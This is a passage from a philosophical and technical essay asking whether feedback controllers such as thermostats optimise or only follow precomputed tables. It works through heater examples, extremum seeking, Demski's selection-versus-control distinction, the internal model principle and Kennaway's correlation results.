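Another, more damaging example is that Byrnes sometimes avoids drinking water so that he won't need the toilet later. A loop that responds to a full bladder has no error to correct at that moment, so it is hard to see how it could produce the decision. He prefers an account in which the brain predicts a plan's consequences and judges how good they are. Rosenblueth and colleagues allowed for prediction in some feedback systems, such as a cat that runs to where the mouse is going to be. But the cat's prediction comes from something other than the current error, and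 negative feedback alone doesn't explain it. If Byrnes is right, a person's pursuit of goals involves a good deal that a thermostat lacks, but it doesn't follow that the thermostat has no goal.

### The room as an optimising system

Flint's definition depends only on where a system ends up and whether disturbances keep it from getting there, not on reference values or perceptions. Here the system is the room with its heater and thermostat, and the target set can be every state in which the room is between 18 and 22 °C.

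The starting states, which Flint calls the basin of attraction, include any indoor temperature at which the equipment still works. When it is 10 °C outdoors and the heater's maximum is 8 kW, a room that starts at 5 °C reaches the target set in about four hours. A room that starts at 35 °C cools to it in about seven hours with the heater off. The room ends up between 18 and 22 °C as long as the outdoor temperature stays between −2 and 22 °C. Above that range the heater can't cool the room, and below it the proportional rule lets the room get too cold.

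The perturbations are where feedback differs most from feedforward. Suppose it is 10 °C outdoors and someone opens a window a little, so that the leak rises from 0.2 to 0.3 kW per degree. A table indexed by outdoor temperature still gives 2 kW, and the room falls to 10 + 2/0.3 = 16.7 °C. With the proportional loop, the room settles where 2 + (20 − T) = 0.3 × (T − 10), which is 19.2 °C. Here are the settled temperatures after this and some other changes:

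| Change, starting from 10 °C outdoors | Fixed 2 kW | Table indexed by outdoor temperature | Proportional loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor temperature falls to 0 °C | 10 °C | 20 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Window raises the leak to 0.3 | 16.7 °C | 16.7 °C | 19.2 °C |
| An oven adds 1 kW | 25 °C | 25 °C | 20.8 °C |
| The heater gives half the power called for | 15 °C | 15 °C | 18.6 °C |

The table indexed by outdoor temperature does better than the loop only in the first row, the case its designer prepared for. A designer could add columns for the windows and the oven, with a sensor for each, but would have to think of them first, whereas the loop needs only its one thermometer. The loop's advantage comes from measuring indoor temperature, whether it uses a formula or a table to set the heating. The seven-row list from the first example, indexed by *indoor* temperature, would keep the room with the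 open window at about 19.5 °C.

The last row is a fault in the controller's own equipment, which engineers have long used feedback to handle. According to *The Engineering of Purpose*, Harold Black of Bell Laboratories worked out in 1927 how to build amplifiers for undersea telephone cables, where vacuum tubes had to work for perhaps twenty years while steadily losing strength. He built in far more amplification than he needed and used negative feedback to throw most of it away. As a result, the ageing of the tubes barely affected the signal.

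### The ball in the bowl

Flint accepts that a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl also meets his definition. If seeking a goal takes no more than that, the claim that thermostats do so isn't very interesting. *Defining optimization* calls cases like this "boring optimization". Most definitions would include any system that settles into a stable state, but people usually care about optimisation because it is surprising or impressive.

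Rosenblueth and colleagues can exclude the ball because, on their scheme, only active behaviour can be purposeful. An object is active only if it is the source of the energy in its output, and the ball just falls. But their own example of passive behaviour is a bird's soaring flight, where the energy is in the surrounding air, and a soaring bird may well be on its way somewhere. The float in a toilet tank might also fail the test, because the rising water does the work of closing the valve. If so, the test can't be right, since the float is one of the oldest kinds of feedback controller.

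A more helpful test is what happens when something moves the resting point. If someone tilts the bowl, the ball comes to rest in a new place. On a 10 °C day, the room with the fixed heater returns to 20 °C from any starting temperature, though slowly, so by Flint's definition it is a weak optimising system, even without a feedback controller. Colder weather lowers the room's resting temperature, just as tilting the bowl moves the ball's resting place. The proportional heater cancels most of this change, and one that also keeps a running total of past errors can cancel all of it.

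Powers's cardboard test also separates the two, because the ball has no sensor to cover. Flint adds that a small change can give some systems a new target. Turning the dial on a thermostat does this, while getting the ball to settle elsewhere means reshaping the bowl. But Flint treats the difference between the ball and such systems as one of degree. People who want "goal-seeking" to mean more than stability can require that a device sense the variable and offset changes that would otherwise move its resting point. Kennaway takes roughly this position in a comment on Sourbut's *Breaking Down Goal-Directed Behaviour* (2022), saying that an entity has a goal if it varies its actions as necessary to bring its observations to certain values. The thermostat meets this condition, unlike the ball. But neither compares alternatives, so this won't persuade anyone who thinks optimising requires comparison.

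### Finding an optimum that nobody supplied

In all the loops so far, somebody supplied the setpoint. Some controllers have no setpoint and have to find the best operating point while they run. A solar panel, for example, delivers the most power at a voltage that changes with the sunlight and the panel's temperature. A controller can measure the power it is getting, but it can't work out the best voltage from that alone.

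One method is extremum seeking. Let u be the controller's action and suppose that the payoff is

payoff = −(u − u*)²

The payoff is highest at u = u*. The controller knows neither u* nor this formula, and can only measure the payoff of whatever it is doing. It keeps an estimate û of the best action and adds a small, fast wobble to it:

u = û + A sin(ωt)

Here A is the size of the wobble and ω its frequency. The controller multiplies the measured payoff by the same sine wave and uses the product to adjust its estimate:

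dû/dt = k × sin(ωt) × payoff

The number k sets how fast û adapts. If û is too low, the payoff is better during the upward half of each wobble than during the downward half, so the product is positive on average and û rises. If û is too high, the opposite happens.

To see how fast this works, write e for the error û − u*. The payoff is then −(e + A sin(ωt))², and multiplying it out gives

dû/dt = −k × [e² sin(ωt) + 2eA sin²(ωt) + A² sin³(ωt)]

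Over a full cycle, sin(ωt) and its cube average zero, while sin²(ωt) averages one half. If the wobble is much faster than the adaptation, e hardly changes during a cycle and only the middle term survives:

average de/dt = −kA × e

So the error shrinks exponentially at the rate kA. With A = 0.5, k = 0.2, time in seconds and a fast enough wobble, an estimate that starts 4 units from the optimum is about 1.5 units away after 10 seconds and 0.2 after 30. If the optimum moves, the estimate follows a little way behind it. The wobble never stops, so even with a perfect estimate the payoff averages −A²/2, or −0.125, instead of zero.

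I think this is a real problem for the precomputation view, because step 3 of its argument says that the running controller compares no alternatives, and this one does. It tries actions on both sides of its estimate, measures how well each does and moves towards the better ones. Identical copies installed on two panels with different best voltages will settle at different voltages. Nothing about the design explains the difference, since the designer knew neither voltage, so there is no design-time answer to screen off, as Kennaway's reply requires.

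The designer chose A, ω, k and the rule for updating û. If the sign of k were reversed, the estimate would move away from the optimum, and on a payoff with two peaks the controller could get stuck on the lower one. A defender of the lookup-table view can therefore say that the whole procedure, including how it uses its memory, was fixed in advance. But the procedure of the solver in the identical box was also fixed in advance, and that solver plainly optimises.

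It is less clear how far the result extends to thermostats. The extremum seeker's averaged error obeys the same kind of equation as the proportional heater's deviation from its settling point, which also shrinks at a constant rate. A graph of the error wouldn't show which controller was given its target. If only the effect counts, the two should be classified the same way, but if optimising requires comparing alternatives, only the extremum seeker optimises as it runs.

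### Using the plant as part of the solver

Online feedback optimisation is a related method for problems with explicit objectives and limits. It connects an optimisation algorithm that would normally run on a model to the real plant, so that measurements replace the model's predictions. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (Hauswirth, He and colleagues, 2024) reviews the method.

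In the small problem from the discussion of solvers, the controller has to choose u between −1 and 1 to minimise (x + u)² + u². This time it can't measure x, only the result, y = x + u. The slope of (x + u)² + u² with respect to u is 2x + 4u, which equals 2y + 2u, so the controller can calculate the slope without knowing x. It applies its current u, measures y, subtracts an eighth of the slope from u and repeats. For x = 1, it goes through the same values of u as the solver did on the way to −0.5, but the solver only held them in memory as guesses, while the controller applies each one to the plant.

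Measuring the result also makes the method less sensitive to mistakes. Suppose the actuator is twice as strong as the designer believed, so that y = x + 2u. For x = 1, the lowest possible cost is now 0.2. A controller that measures x and looks up the old answer in a table still applies u = −0.5, for a cost of 0.25. The feedback version settles at u = −1/3, for a cost of 0.222, even though it calculates its slope with the wrong strength. Some mistakes still make it fail. If the actuator works backwards, for example, u goes to its limit and stays there.

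In *Experimental Validation of Feedback Optimization in Power Distribution Grids*, Ortmann, Hauswirth and colleagues (2020) tested feedback optimisation on a real electricity distribution grid. They compared three controllers that had to keep voltages within limits by adjusting the reactive power of inverters, the devices that connect equipment such as solar panels to the grid. Reactive power shifts the voltage without delivering net energy. The fixed local rule that recent grid codes recommend, in which each inverter responds only to its own voltage, gave suboptimal regulation. A central model-based optimiser needed an accurate grid model and measurements of all the loads to work properly. The feedback optimiser needed to know only how strongly each inverter affects the voltages, and approximate values were enough.

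## The view that the answer depends on the definition and the boundary

A bad guess from the feedback optimiser disturbs the plant, whereas one from the solver in the small example wastes a little computing time. Demski's *Selection vs Control* generalises differences like this into a distinction between two clusters of things that people call optimisers, which he names selection and control. He thinks the word fits both, but admits he can't define either cluster precisely.

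### Many candidates or one path

Demski's standard example of selection is simulated annealing, a method in which a program tries a solution, scores it and tries another, sometimes accepting a worse one to avoid getting stuck. The program can construct any candidate and score it directly. Trying one candidate doesn't affect how good another is, and only the final answer counts.

His standard example of control is a heat-seeking missile. It flies only once, so it can't try a hundred courses and keep the best. Each turn affects both the outcome and the courses it can still take.

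This makes a controller's success harder to measure, as Yudkowsky's score in bits shows. Suppose a heater measures only the outdoor temperature. Every minute, its program simulates the house with the windows shut and tries 81 power settings, from 0 to 8 kW in steps of 0.1 kW. On a 10 °C day, 2 kW brings the simulated room to exactly 20 °C. The program has picked the best of 81 candidates, which scores 6.3 bits. Nobody has to imagine the alternatives, because the program has just tried them.

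But suppose someone leaves a window open, which doubles the leak. The real room settles at 15 °C. Other settings would have left it somewhere between 10 and 30 °C, and half of that range is at least as close to 20 °C as 15 °C is, so the heater scores only 1 bit. This second score depends on temperatures that the room never reached. It also depends on what the scorer thinks the heater is for, since a landlord who wants low bills would rank the outcomes differently.

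Demski thinks the two scores measure different things. A search can only be as good as its model, while the controller that contains the search is scored on what happens in the world. He thinks people who mix the two up are confusing the model with the world.

### From the bottle cap to the chess program

Demski arranges his examples in a series, starting with a bottle cap, which has no meaningful sensors or actuators. (Years later, a reader pointed out that a cap pushes back in proportion to the pressure in the bottle until it breaks, which arguably makes it a proportional controller.) A thermostat has a sensor, an actuator and a rule for correcting the temperature it measures. Real thermostats store their target temperature, but a device with many sensors and actuators could do similar work without any single part representing the target. Plants, for example, achieve complicated things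 in complicated surroundings, but nobody can point to a part that represents their goal.

A guided missile may also have a simple model of the world, which it uses to track its target. Demski guesses that the missile gets its steering commands from formulas, but is not sure that real missiles work this way. If they do, the missile has a model and an explicit objective but is not an optimiser under the definition that Hubinger and colleagues use, because it doesn't search.

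A chess program belongs to both clusters. It is a controller because it plays each game once and can't take moves back, but it also does selection, because it chooses each move by examining and scoring many possible moves. Demski says the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it, but he suspects that things become "agent-like" somewhere earlier in the series.

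The nesting also goes the other way. People often use search to design controllers, and a sophisticated search algorithm has its own control problem, because each candidate it tries uses computing time it can't get back.

One reader objected to the idea that control is what remains when search takes too much computation. If a hot tub is at 60 °F and its owner wants 102 °F, no sequence of switching the heater on and off will beat leaving it on until the water is warm enough. In this reader's view, people search when they can't do the control theory. Demski replied that chess, which has perfectly known rules, no chance and no hidden information, is the extreme case of a problem where search is useful. The hot tub does show that the series isn't a ranking by quality, because a thermostat that doesn't search may do as well as anything could.

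### Three attempts at a test

Demski then looks for a property that would separate the clusters, starting with the quality of the feedback. If scoring a candidate took infinite effort, a search could only make one guess without checking it, as a controller does. If scoring took no effort, the search could check every candidate. However, he still counts the usual method of training neural networks as selection, although it scores candidates only roughly, from samples of the data, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller.

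Demski next suggests that a controller's earlier choices change its later ones. The multi-armed bandit is a difficult case for this idea. In this standard problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts. Pulling one lever has no effect on the others, so the gambler can return to any machine at any time. Demski still calls this control, because every pull wins or loses real money. Similarly, the extremum-seeking controller on the solar panel compares alternatives, as a selector does, but loses power by doing so for as long as it runs.

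The bandit example leads Demski to distinguish offline from online algorithms. Only the end result of an offline algorithm matters, so it can run for millions of steps before producing anything useful, whereas every step of an online algorithm counts. Few people would train a neural network from scratch inside a live website, because visitors would have to put up with the early versions. Demski thinks this is the best of his definitions, but it doesn't fit natural selection, which he considers an obvious case of selection even though it is much more like an online process. One reader doubted that natural selection belongs with selection, since it can only modify existing organisms, an organism's fitness depends on what else has evolved, and there is no final output.

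At the end of the essay, Demski considers whether he has been sorting kinds of analysis instead of kinds of object. We can treat a training algorithm as a controller by viewing it from outside and asking how well its one finished network does in the real world. We can also look inside a controller for beliefs, goals and plans, or imagine what they would be if it had any. Both approaches are useful for a game-playing program. Demski says he is probably still somewhat confused about the issue, and one of Hubinger's co-authors agreed that the distinction is better understood as one between kinds of analysis.

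### Searching a model and acting on the world

One suggestion from other readers was that selection and control have different type signatures, a programming term for the kinds of thing a procedure takes in and gives out. On this view, selection sets the values of variables in a model, which may not correspond to anything real, while control acts directly on the environment and may have no model.

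Suppose someone wants to find the heaviest rock in a pile that doesn't exceed a reference weight. They can compare the rocks on a balance, keeping the best one so far. Or they can weigh every rock, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and search the spreadsheet in the same way. The algorithm is the same, but they can use the spreadsheet later to answer other questions, such as which rocks add up to 10 kg. The spreadsheet also introduces new possible errors, such as mistyping a weight.

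Another suggestion, from a reader, was to drop the term "control" and distinguish internal optimisation (search) from external optimisation (Flint's optimising systems). Sourbut draws a similar contrast between deliberation and reaction. The reader thought that all internal optimisers would also be external ones. The heater with the open window is a counterexample, because it searches well inside a wrong model and the room stays at 15 °C. The reader replied that the *computer's memory* still moves reliably to the answer, so the search is an optimising system if we draw the boundary around the computer instead of the house. This saves the claim only by changing which system it is about.

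A harder case is an optimiser that doesn't go through a series of guesses. Some problems have a formula for the answer. If deviation costs a per unit squared and fuel costs b, the small control problem becomes

minimise a × (x + u)² + b × u²

Setting the slope to zero gives u = −a × x / (a + b), which is −x/2 when both costs are 1. Suppose one device receives x, a and b and does this algebra, while another always applies −x/2. If fuel becomes three times as expensive (b = 3), then at x = 1 the first device switches to −0.25, for a total cost of 0.75. The second stays at −0.5, for a total cost of 1.

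The device that does the algebra finds the best action for any prices it is given. Most people would say it solves an optimisation problem, but it compares no alternatives. Under step 1 of the precomputation argument, optimising requires comparison, so defenders of the argument must either deny that this device optimises or widen the step to include deriving an answer from an objective. The wider version still excludes the proportional heater, because the heater has no objective.

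### Selected and predicted behaviour

Raymond Douglas's essay *Optimisation*, from May 2026, distinguishes two ways something can come to be very good at achieving an outcome. Its behaviour may be guided by predictions of how to achieve the outcome, or a process may have selected the behaviour because it achieved the outcome. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics by selection, while a hacker gets into a secure system by prediction. Dog breeding combines the two.

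Douglas's terms are easy to confuse with Demski's. A program that plays Connect Four by searching through future moves contains selection in Demski's sense, but Douglas lists it as predictive. When a commenter asked whether prediction is a kind of internal selection among hypotheses, another guessed that a predictive optimiser is defined by having beliefs about the outside world.

Douglas warns of three mistakes people make when they take a selected thing for a predicting one. They expect it to cope with new situations better than it does, they read intention into it, and, when they see little computation going on, they underrate how much searching went into making it. The precomputation view is meant to prevent the third mistake.

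The thermostat itself is harder to classify. In a footnote, Douglas counts behaviour as guided by predictions even if the entity makes none, as long as a predicting entity crafted it. An engineer's thermostat would then be predictive, and an animal's temperature reflex would be selective, even if both followed the same formula. He also says predictive optimisers generalise to achieve their goals, at least within some model of the world. But the designed thermostat next to the candle let the room go cold, as an evolved device with the same formula would have done. The designer's predictions can't help with a situation the designer left out, unless the designer is still there to make new ones.

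### Moving the maker in and out

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes the maker's role easier to see by defining agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A device that changes its actions but keeps the same policy, or control law, has not adapted in this sense.

Suppose the proportional rule controls a heat pump, which can heat or cool, and the fitter wires the pump backwards so that it cools the room when it should heat it. As the room cools, the rule increases the power, which cools the room faster until the pump is running at full power. The actions have changed a great deal but the rule is still the same, so there is no agent when the boundary is drawn around the thermostat.

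If the boundary includes both the thermostat and the engineer who designed it, the larger system is an agent, because an engineer who knew that the pump would remove heat would have reversed the sign of the rule. The same applies to the controller with a gain of 0.618. If its designer had known that the actuator was four times as strong, the same Riccati method would have given a gain of 0.236, whereas the controller on its own keeps 0.618.

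This seems to support the precomputation view, because the designer does all the adapting, but the definition also treats a thermostat and a bottle cap alike. If screwing caps on made bottles leak, the cap's designer would have made something else, so the cap and its designer together form an agent, and the cap alone does not. The definition therefore leaves out a difference central to the goal-seeking view, that a thermostat corrects for an open window while a cap corrects for almost nothing.

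Other controllers can qualify even if the boundary excludes their makers. The adaptive controller from the 2009 discussion, which compares the plant with a model and retunes itself, would change its inner rule if the plant changed in a way its retuning mechanism could detect. Whether this counts as a change of policy depends on another boundary, inside the device. The policy changes if it is defined as the inner rule, but not if it is defined as the whole procedure, including the retuning, because the new behaviour is then only the effect of a different internal state. Extremum seeking raises the same question, since its estimate could count as part of its policy or part of its memory.

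### Predicting a device by its goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we can attribute goals to a device without looking inside it. We can predict what something will do from physics, from what it was designed to do, or by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires and working out what such an agent ought to do. Dennett called the last of these the intentional stance. In his view, attributing goals to something is justified when doing so predicts its behaviour well, and he was willing to apply this to thermostats.

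A visitor who knows nothing about heating can use the stance. The visitor assumes that the heater "wants" 20 °C and expects the room to stay near that temperature after someone opens a window on a 10 °C day. The room settles at 18.6 °C with the proportional heater, which is close to the visitor's prediction, but at 15 °C with the fixed heater, which is far below it. The engineer doesn't need the stance for either heater, because the formula gives a better answer for little more effort. The accuracy of a prediction based on goals therefore depends on the heater, while its usefulness depends on who is predicting.

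The visitor also has to choose the right goal. Next to the candle, the visitor can predict the temperature correctly by assuming that the thermostat's goal is "a warm sensor" rather than "a warm room". Dennett remarked on how little a thermostat's goal specifies. Nothing in the device is specific to rooms, and it could equally regulate the water in a bath or the speed of a car.

Dennett's intentional stance doesn't distinguish between the two outwardly identical boxes, one with a solver and one with a table, because both behave as if they wanted the cheapest correction. A commenter on *Optimisation* applied another of Dennett's phrases, "competence without comprehension", to things that selection has made good at a task, and the phrase would also fit the table.

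### Questions that remain after the definitions

The dependence view would end the dispute if people who agreed on a definition had nothing left to disagree about. Four heaters are enough to test this. The third column of the table shows the temperature at which the room settles on a 10 °C day after an open window doubles the heat leak. The last column shows what happens when someone reverses the effect of the equipment, so that calling for heat cools the room.

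| Heater | Searches? | Room with the window open | Changes its rule when the effect is reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 kW | No | 15 °C | No |
| Proportional | No | 18.6 °C | No |
| Searches a fixed simulation, using the outdoor temperature | Yes | 15 °C | No |
| Searches a simulation that it keeps correcting from room measurements | Yes | About 20 °C | Yes, once the correction has caught up |

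Hubinger and colleagues' definition picks out the two heaters that search. A test based on resisting disturbances picks out the proportional heater and the last one, and the causal definition, with the makers left out, picks out only the last. The dependence view is right that no experiment will settle which group deserves the name "optimiser", but every entry in the table is a fact that someone could check by looking inside the device or opening a window to disturb it. Demski recommends studying the different distinctions separately and working out what each implies for safety, rather than treating his own as the end of the discussion.

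The most important disagreement is about whether knowing that a system uses search helps predict how it will behave on unfamiliar inputs. Hubinger's co-author said they had concentrated on search partly because of an intuition that a selector given a very different input would still choose something that scores well on its objective, while a controller seemed more likely to stop working. The co-author had little confidence in this argument and thought a system might behave coherently in a very wide range of situations without any search. The group would have preferred a distinction based on behaviour, because behaviour is what causes harm, but hadn't found one.

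In the heater examples, the intuition seems to hold for some changes but not others. A search copes well with a new objective or starting point if its model covers them, though the device that recalculated for expensive fuel managed this without searching. Feedback copes with disturbances that nobody modelled, as long as they affect the sensor's reading and the actuator still pushes in the right direction. With an open window, the third heater does worse than the second, even though only the third searches.

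## Can every feedback loop be written as a table?

A seven-row list was enough to describe the proportional heater, and it made the precomputation view easy to believe. People who call a feedback controller "just a lookup table" usually have such a list in mind, but they could mean any of three things:

- The controller's action depends only on the current reading, through a rule that never changes.
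- The action depends on the current reading and on the controller's state (what it remembers), through a rule that never changes.
- The whole loop, including the room and the weather, goes from each moment to the next by a rule that never changes.

The current temperature reading alone determines the output of the proportional heater, but not that of Kennaway's thermostat, which turns the heating on at 20 °C and off at 21 °C. At 20.5 °C, the heating is on if the temperature last reached 20 °C and off if it last reached 21 °C.

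### A heater with a running total

The claim fails more seriously for controllers that hold their setpoint exactly. Suppose the room heater also keeps a running total of past errors, S, and follows the rule

P = 2 + (20 − T) + 0.1 × S

Each hour at one degree below the setpoint adds 1 to S, and each hour at one degree above subtracts 1, so S is measured in degree-hours. Engineers call the part that keeps this total an integrator.

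The room is at 20 °C and S is zero when the outdoor temperature falls from 10 to 0 °C. The room cools at first, reaching a low of about 18.7 °C after four hours. S grows all this time, so the heater gives more and more heat. After a day the room is within a quarter of a degree of the setpoint, and it eventually settles at 20 °C with S at 20 degree-hours. Here are the settled values for this and two other conditions:

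| Conditions | Reading | Running total | Heater power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C outdoors | 20 °C | 0 | 2 kW |
| 10 °C outdoors, window open a little (leak 0.3) | 20 °C | 10 | 3 kW |
| 0 °C outdoors | 20 °C | 20 | 4 kW |

A table indexed by the reading alone could not hold the room steadily at 20 °C in all three conditions, because the same row would have to give three different outputs, 2, 3 and 4 kW.

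Bechhoefer calls the proportional heater's lasting error "proportional droop". The integrator removes it because the room's temperature can't settle while S is changing, and S stops changing only when the error is zero. S can then stay at any value, so the heater can keep supplying whatever extra heat the weather requires.

The steam-engine governor has the same droop. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, complains that standard accounts describe it as keeping the engine's speed constant, when the speed still depends slightly on the load. He adds that control systems that can hold a precise setpoint have a different causal structure.

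The integrator also makes part of the design work unnecessary. Without the engineer's 2 in the formula, the room would still settle at 20 °C, and S would build up to 20 degree-hours in ordinary weather. Bechhoefer points out that a loop with an integrator tends to the setpoint whatever the size of the integral gain, which is 0.1 here. The gain does affect how the room gets there. With a gain of 1, the room would return to 20 °C in about five hours but then overshoot by about 0.2 degrees. In real systems, which have delays, too high a gain can make the loop oscillate without ever settling.

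### The internal model principle

A running total is the right kind of memory for a lasting change in the weather, but not for every disturbance. If the outdoor temperature swings 5 degrees either side of 10 °C every day, a controller with a running total still lets the room swing by about 0.8 degrees either side of 20 °C. To remove the swing completely, the controller needs a part that can keep a 24-hour cycle going by itself and uses the error to adjust the cycle's size and timing.

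This is an example of the internal model principle, which *The internal model principle of control theory* (Wonham and Francis, 1976) helped to establish. According to the principle, a controller that completely removes the effect of some class of disturbances, and keeps doing so when the plant changes somewhat, must act on the error and contain a part that can generate disturbances of the same kind. Sontag, in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, gives the integrator as the typical case for constant disturbances, since an integrator's total stays constant when nothing is added to it. He also explains that the condition about a changing plant, or something like it, is necessary because a system whose output is zero whatever happens outside regulates perfectly without containing a model of anything.

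"Model" means much less here than in ordinary use. The integrator contains no description of walls, windows or weather, but once the room has settled, 0.1 × S equals the extra heat that the room is losing. In 2009, Kennaway used "model" to mean a signal inside a device that corresponds to something in the world, and 0.1 × S comes close to that. He said that a thermostat has no model, and he was right about simple thermostats, which don't hold their setpoints exactly and so aren't covered by the principle.

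Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, proves a version of the principle for systems described only by their states and the rules for moving between them. He assumes that the controller's next state depends only on its current one while the error is zero, and that different states of the outside world can be told apart by what the controller does. The controller's states must then go through the same sequence as the outside world's. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explainer on LessWrong, more or less accepts the complaint that the proof assumes its conclusion. It says the interesting claim is that the assumptions hold for real controllers that are doing their job.

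The assumption that the controller runs on its own state is more useful for the dispute about optimising. When the room is at 20 °C and it is 0 °C outdoors, the thermometer reading is the same as on a mild day, so the controller sets the extra 2 kW of heating entirely from memory. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) show in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* that a controller of this kind can be interpreted as a Bayesian reasoner that keeps track of a hidden world. The reasoner is very simple, because its conclusions don't depend on its current observation. The observations that mattered came earlier, while the room was cold.

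### Getting the table back

The precomputation view can survive all this by adding a column for the controller's state. Here is part of the list for a heater that updates its running total every six minutes:

| Reading | Running total now | Heater power | Running total six minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 °C | 0 | 3 kW | 0.1 |
| 19 °C | 20 | 5 kW | 20.1 |
| 20 °C | 0 | 2 kW | 0 |
| 20 °C | 20 | 4 kW | 20 |
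| 21 °C | 20 | 3 kW | 19.9 |

Every entry is fixed before anyone switches the heater on. Baltieri and colleagues also define a controller this way for their mathematical purposes, as a set of states, a set of inputs, and a function that gives the next state for each combination. So the claim about readings and state together is true of any deterministic controller, including the integrating heater.

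The designer could omit the state column. If S was zero at the start, the readings since then determine its present value, so the list could be indexed by the entire history of readings instead. Block's conversation machine works this way, looking up everything the two speakers have typed so far. Such lists soon become impossibly long, but that is a practical objection.

Adding the state changes what the table shows. The designer wrote the row that gives 4 kW for a reading of 20 °C and a total of 20, but didn't know that the heater would use that row this evening. The heater reached it by adding up the temperature errors while the room was cold.

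The claim about the whole loop covers the outdoor temperature, the room and the heater together. Baltieri and colleagues also write this as a single function from the combined state of environment, plant and controller to the next combined state. Such a function exists for any deterministic system, including a ball rolling in a bowl, but no designer wrote it and nothing consults it. The entries in its table depend on how fast the room leaks heat and what the weather does next, and the integrating heater works even if nobody knew either. The function therefore does not support the idea that somebody worked out the result beforehand.

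### What the argument would also exclude

The state-indexed table has a different problem, which is that it covers too much. In the small control problem with a run-time solver, the solver improved its guess u by subtracting an eighth of the slope, 2x + 4u. As long as the guess stays within its limits, this simplifies to

next u = u/2 − x/4

A designer could store every step of this kind in a list indexed by x and u, and a device could then carry out gradient descent by looking up one row after another. The same is true of a chess program or the program that trains a neural network. If a program uses random numbers, they can count as part of its input.

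The objection raised about the two boxes applies here too. If following fixed rules disqualifies a device, no computer program optimises anything while it runs. This is a particular problem for the precomputation view, which depends on something having optimised at *design* time. The Riccati calculation that produced the gain of 0.618 also followed a fixed rule, which turned each value of p into the next. A computer doing that calculation in the designer's office would be following a table as much as the heater is. Unless a further premise separates some tables from others, the argument rules out an optimiser in the office as well as in the heater.

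The premise could be that optimising requires comparing alternatives, as in step 1 of the original argument or in what *Selection vs Control* calls selection. A chess program compares alternatives, but the integrating heater doesn't. Extremum seeking, in which a controller tries actions on both sides of its estimate, would also count as optimising. But gradient descent is a problem for this premise, because the rule u/2 − x/4 only moves each guess in the direction that lowers the cost, without scoring or comparing guesses.

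Defenders could widen the premise to include any procedure that moves down the slope of a cost function, but then it would include the integrator. Suppose the heater used only its running total of errors and changed its power so slowly that the room always had time to settle. An extra kilowatt eventually warms this room by 5 degrees, so the slope of the squared error (20 − T)² with respect to power is −10 × (20 − T). Moving down that slope means changing the power in proportion to 20 − T, which is what adding up the errors does. The heater is then doing gradient descent on the squared error, using measured temperatures where a solver would calculate them.

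Another possible premise is that the device must represent its objective, as Hubinger and colleagues require. This excludes the integrator, which stores a setpoint but no squared error. But it also seems to exclude the simplified rule u/2 − x/4, in which the cost function no longer appears. The longer version, which calculates the slope from the cost, would pass. Simplifying the algebra would therefore stop the program from counting as an optimiser, even though its guesses would be the same. People who care about what a system represents may accept this, but it is a strange result for anyone who wants to know what the system does.

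Another premise, closer to the ordinary meaning of "precomputed", is that each row must hold an answer somebody has already worked out. Bemporad and colleagues' controllers satisfy it, because each region of their tables holds the best action for the problem as the designer posed it. Most rows in the solver's list hold only a step towards an answer. The integrating heater's list is more like the solver's, since nobody need have worked out that 4 kW is right for tonight, and the heater reaches that output by a series of corrections. On this premise a solver optimises when it runs, but it is hard to say that the heater's result was finished at design time.

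These premises lead to different conclusions, and each needs its own defence. None of them follows from the fact that a device can be written as a table, because that is true of both the devices each premise counts as optimisers and the devices it excludes.

### Acting on a disturbance that nothing senses

Someone who wanted to discover a controller's table by watching it might record its readings and actions and look for a relationship. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, shows how badly this can go. The controller in the paper's first example has only an integrator:

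rate of change of output = k × (setpoint − reading)

reading = output + disturbance

The disturbance stands for everything else that affects the reading, and the controller has no sensor for it. Kennaway set the setpoint to zero and k to 100 per second, so that the controller settles in about a hundredth of a second. The disturbance wandered smoothly and at random, changing over about a second. In a simulation of 1,000 seconds, the correlations were:

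| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and output | Yes | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and reading | Yes | 0.043 |
| Disturbance and output | No | −0.999 |

Correlations below about 0.05 are indistinguishable from zero in these simulations. The controller's output mirrors a disturbance that it never senses directly. Its only information about the disturbance comes from the reading, yet the reading appears unrelated to either the disturbance or the output. Powers had found the same pattern in people using a control stick.

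The strong correlation results from good control. The reading is the sum of the output and the disturbance, so if the controller keeps the reading close to zero, the output must be nearly the opposite of the disturbance. The disturbance varied about 23 times as much as the reading. When something pushes a ball in a bowl, by contrast, the ball's position and the force pulling it back both change in proportion to the push, so both correlate with the push.

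The near-zero correlation between reading and output has another cause. The reading determines how fast the output *changes*. In the long run, a quantity that stays within bounds is uncorrelated with its own rate of change, because it passes through the same values on the way up and on the way down. The correlation would therefore be near zero even if the controller worked badly. When Kennaway made the disturbances ten times faster than the controller could settle, the output no longer followed the disturbance but was still uncorrelated with the reading.

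The result therefore doesn't apply to every good feedback loop. With a fixed setpoint, the proportional heater's power is a straight-line function of the temperature, so power and temperature have a correlation of −1 however well the heater works. A proportional controller in the paper showed almost no correlation between output and reading (−0.041), but its setpoint was moving.

Kennaway's integrating controller still has a table indexed by reading and state, and its past readings determine its output exactly. But the correlations rule out finding that table by matching each reading with the action at the same moment. Knowing most of the disturbance doesn't help much either. In another run, an observer could measure 90% of the disturbance's variation, yet the sum of the measured part and the output had a correlation of only 0.13 with the reading. This correlation shrinks as control improves.

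Feedforward can also hide a causal link, but less robustly. In the exercise *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021), a householder measures the temperature outside and sets the heating to cancel its effect on the house. If the setting is exactly right, indoor and outdoor temperatures are uncorrelated, even though the outdoor temperature affects the indoor one. If the householder multiplies the outdoor temperature by 0.999 instead of 1, the cancellation is no longer exact. The person who chose the multiplier had to work out the cancellation in advance, whereas Kennaway's loop does the cancelling as it runs, and its pattern of correlations survives changes in k as long as the controller remains much faster than the disturbance.

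### Rules that change in use

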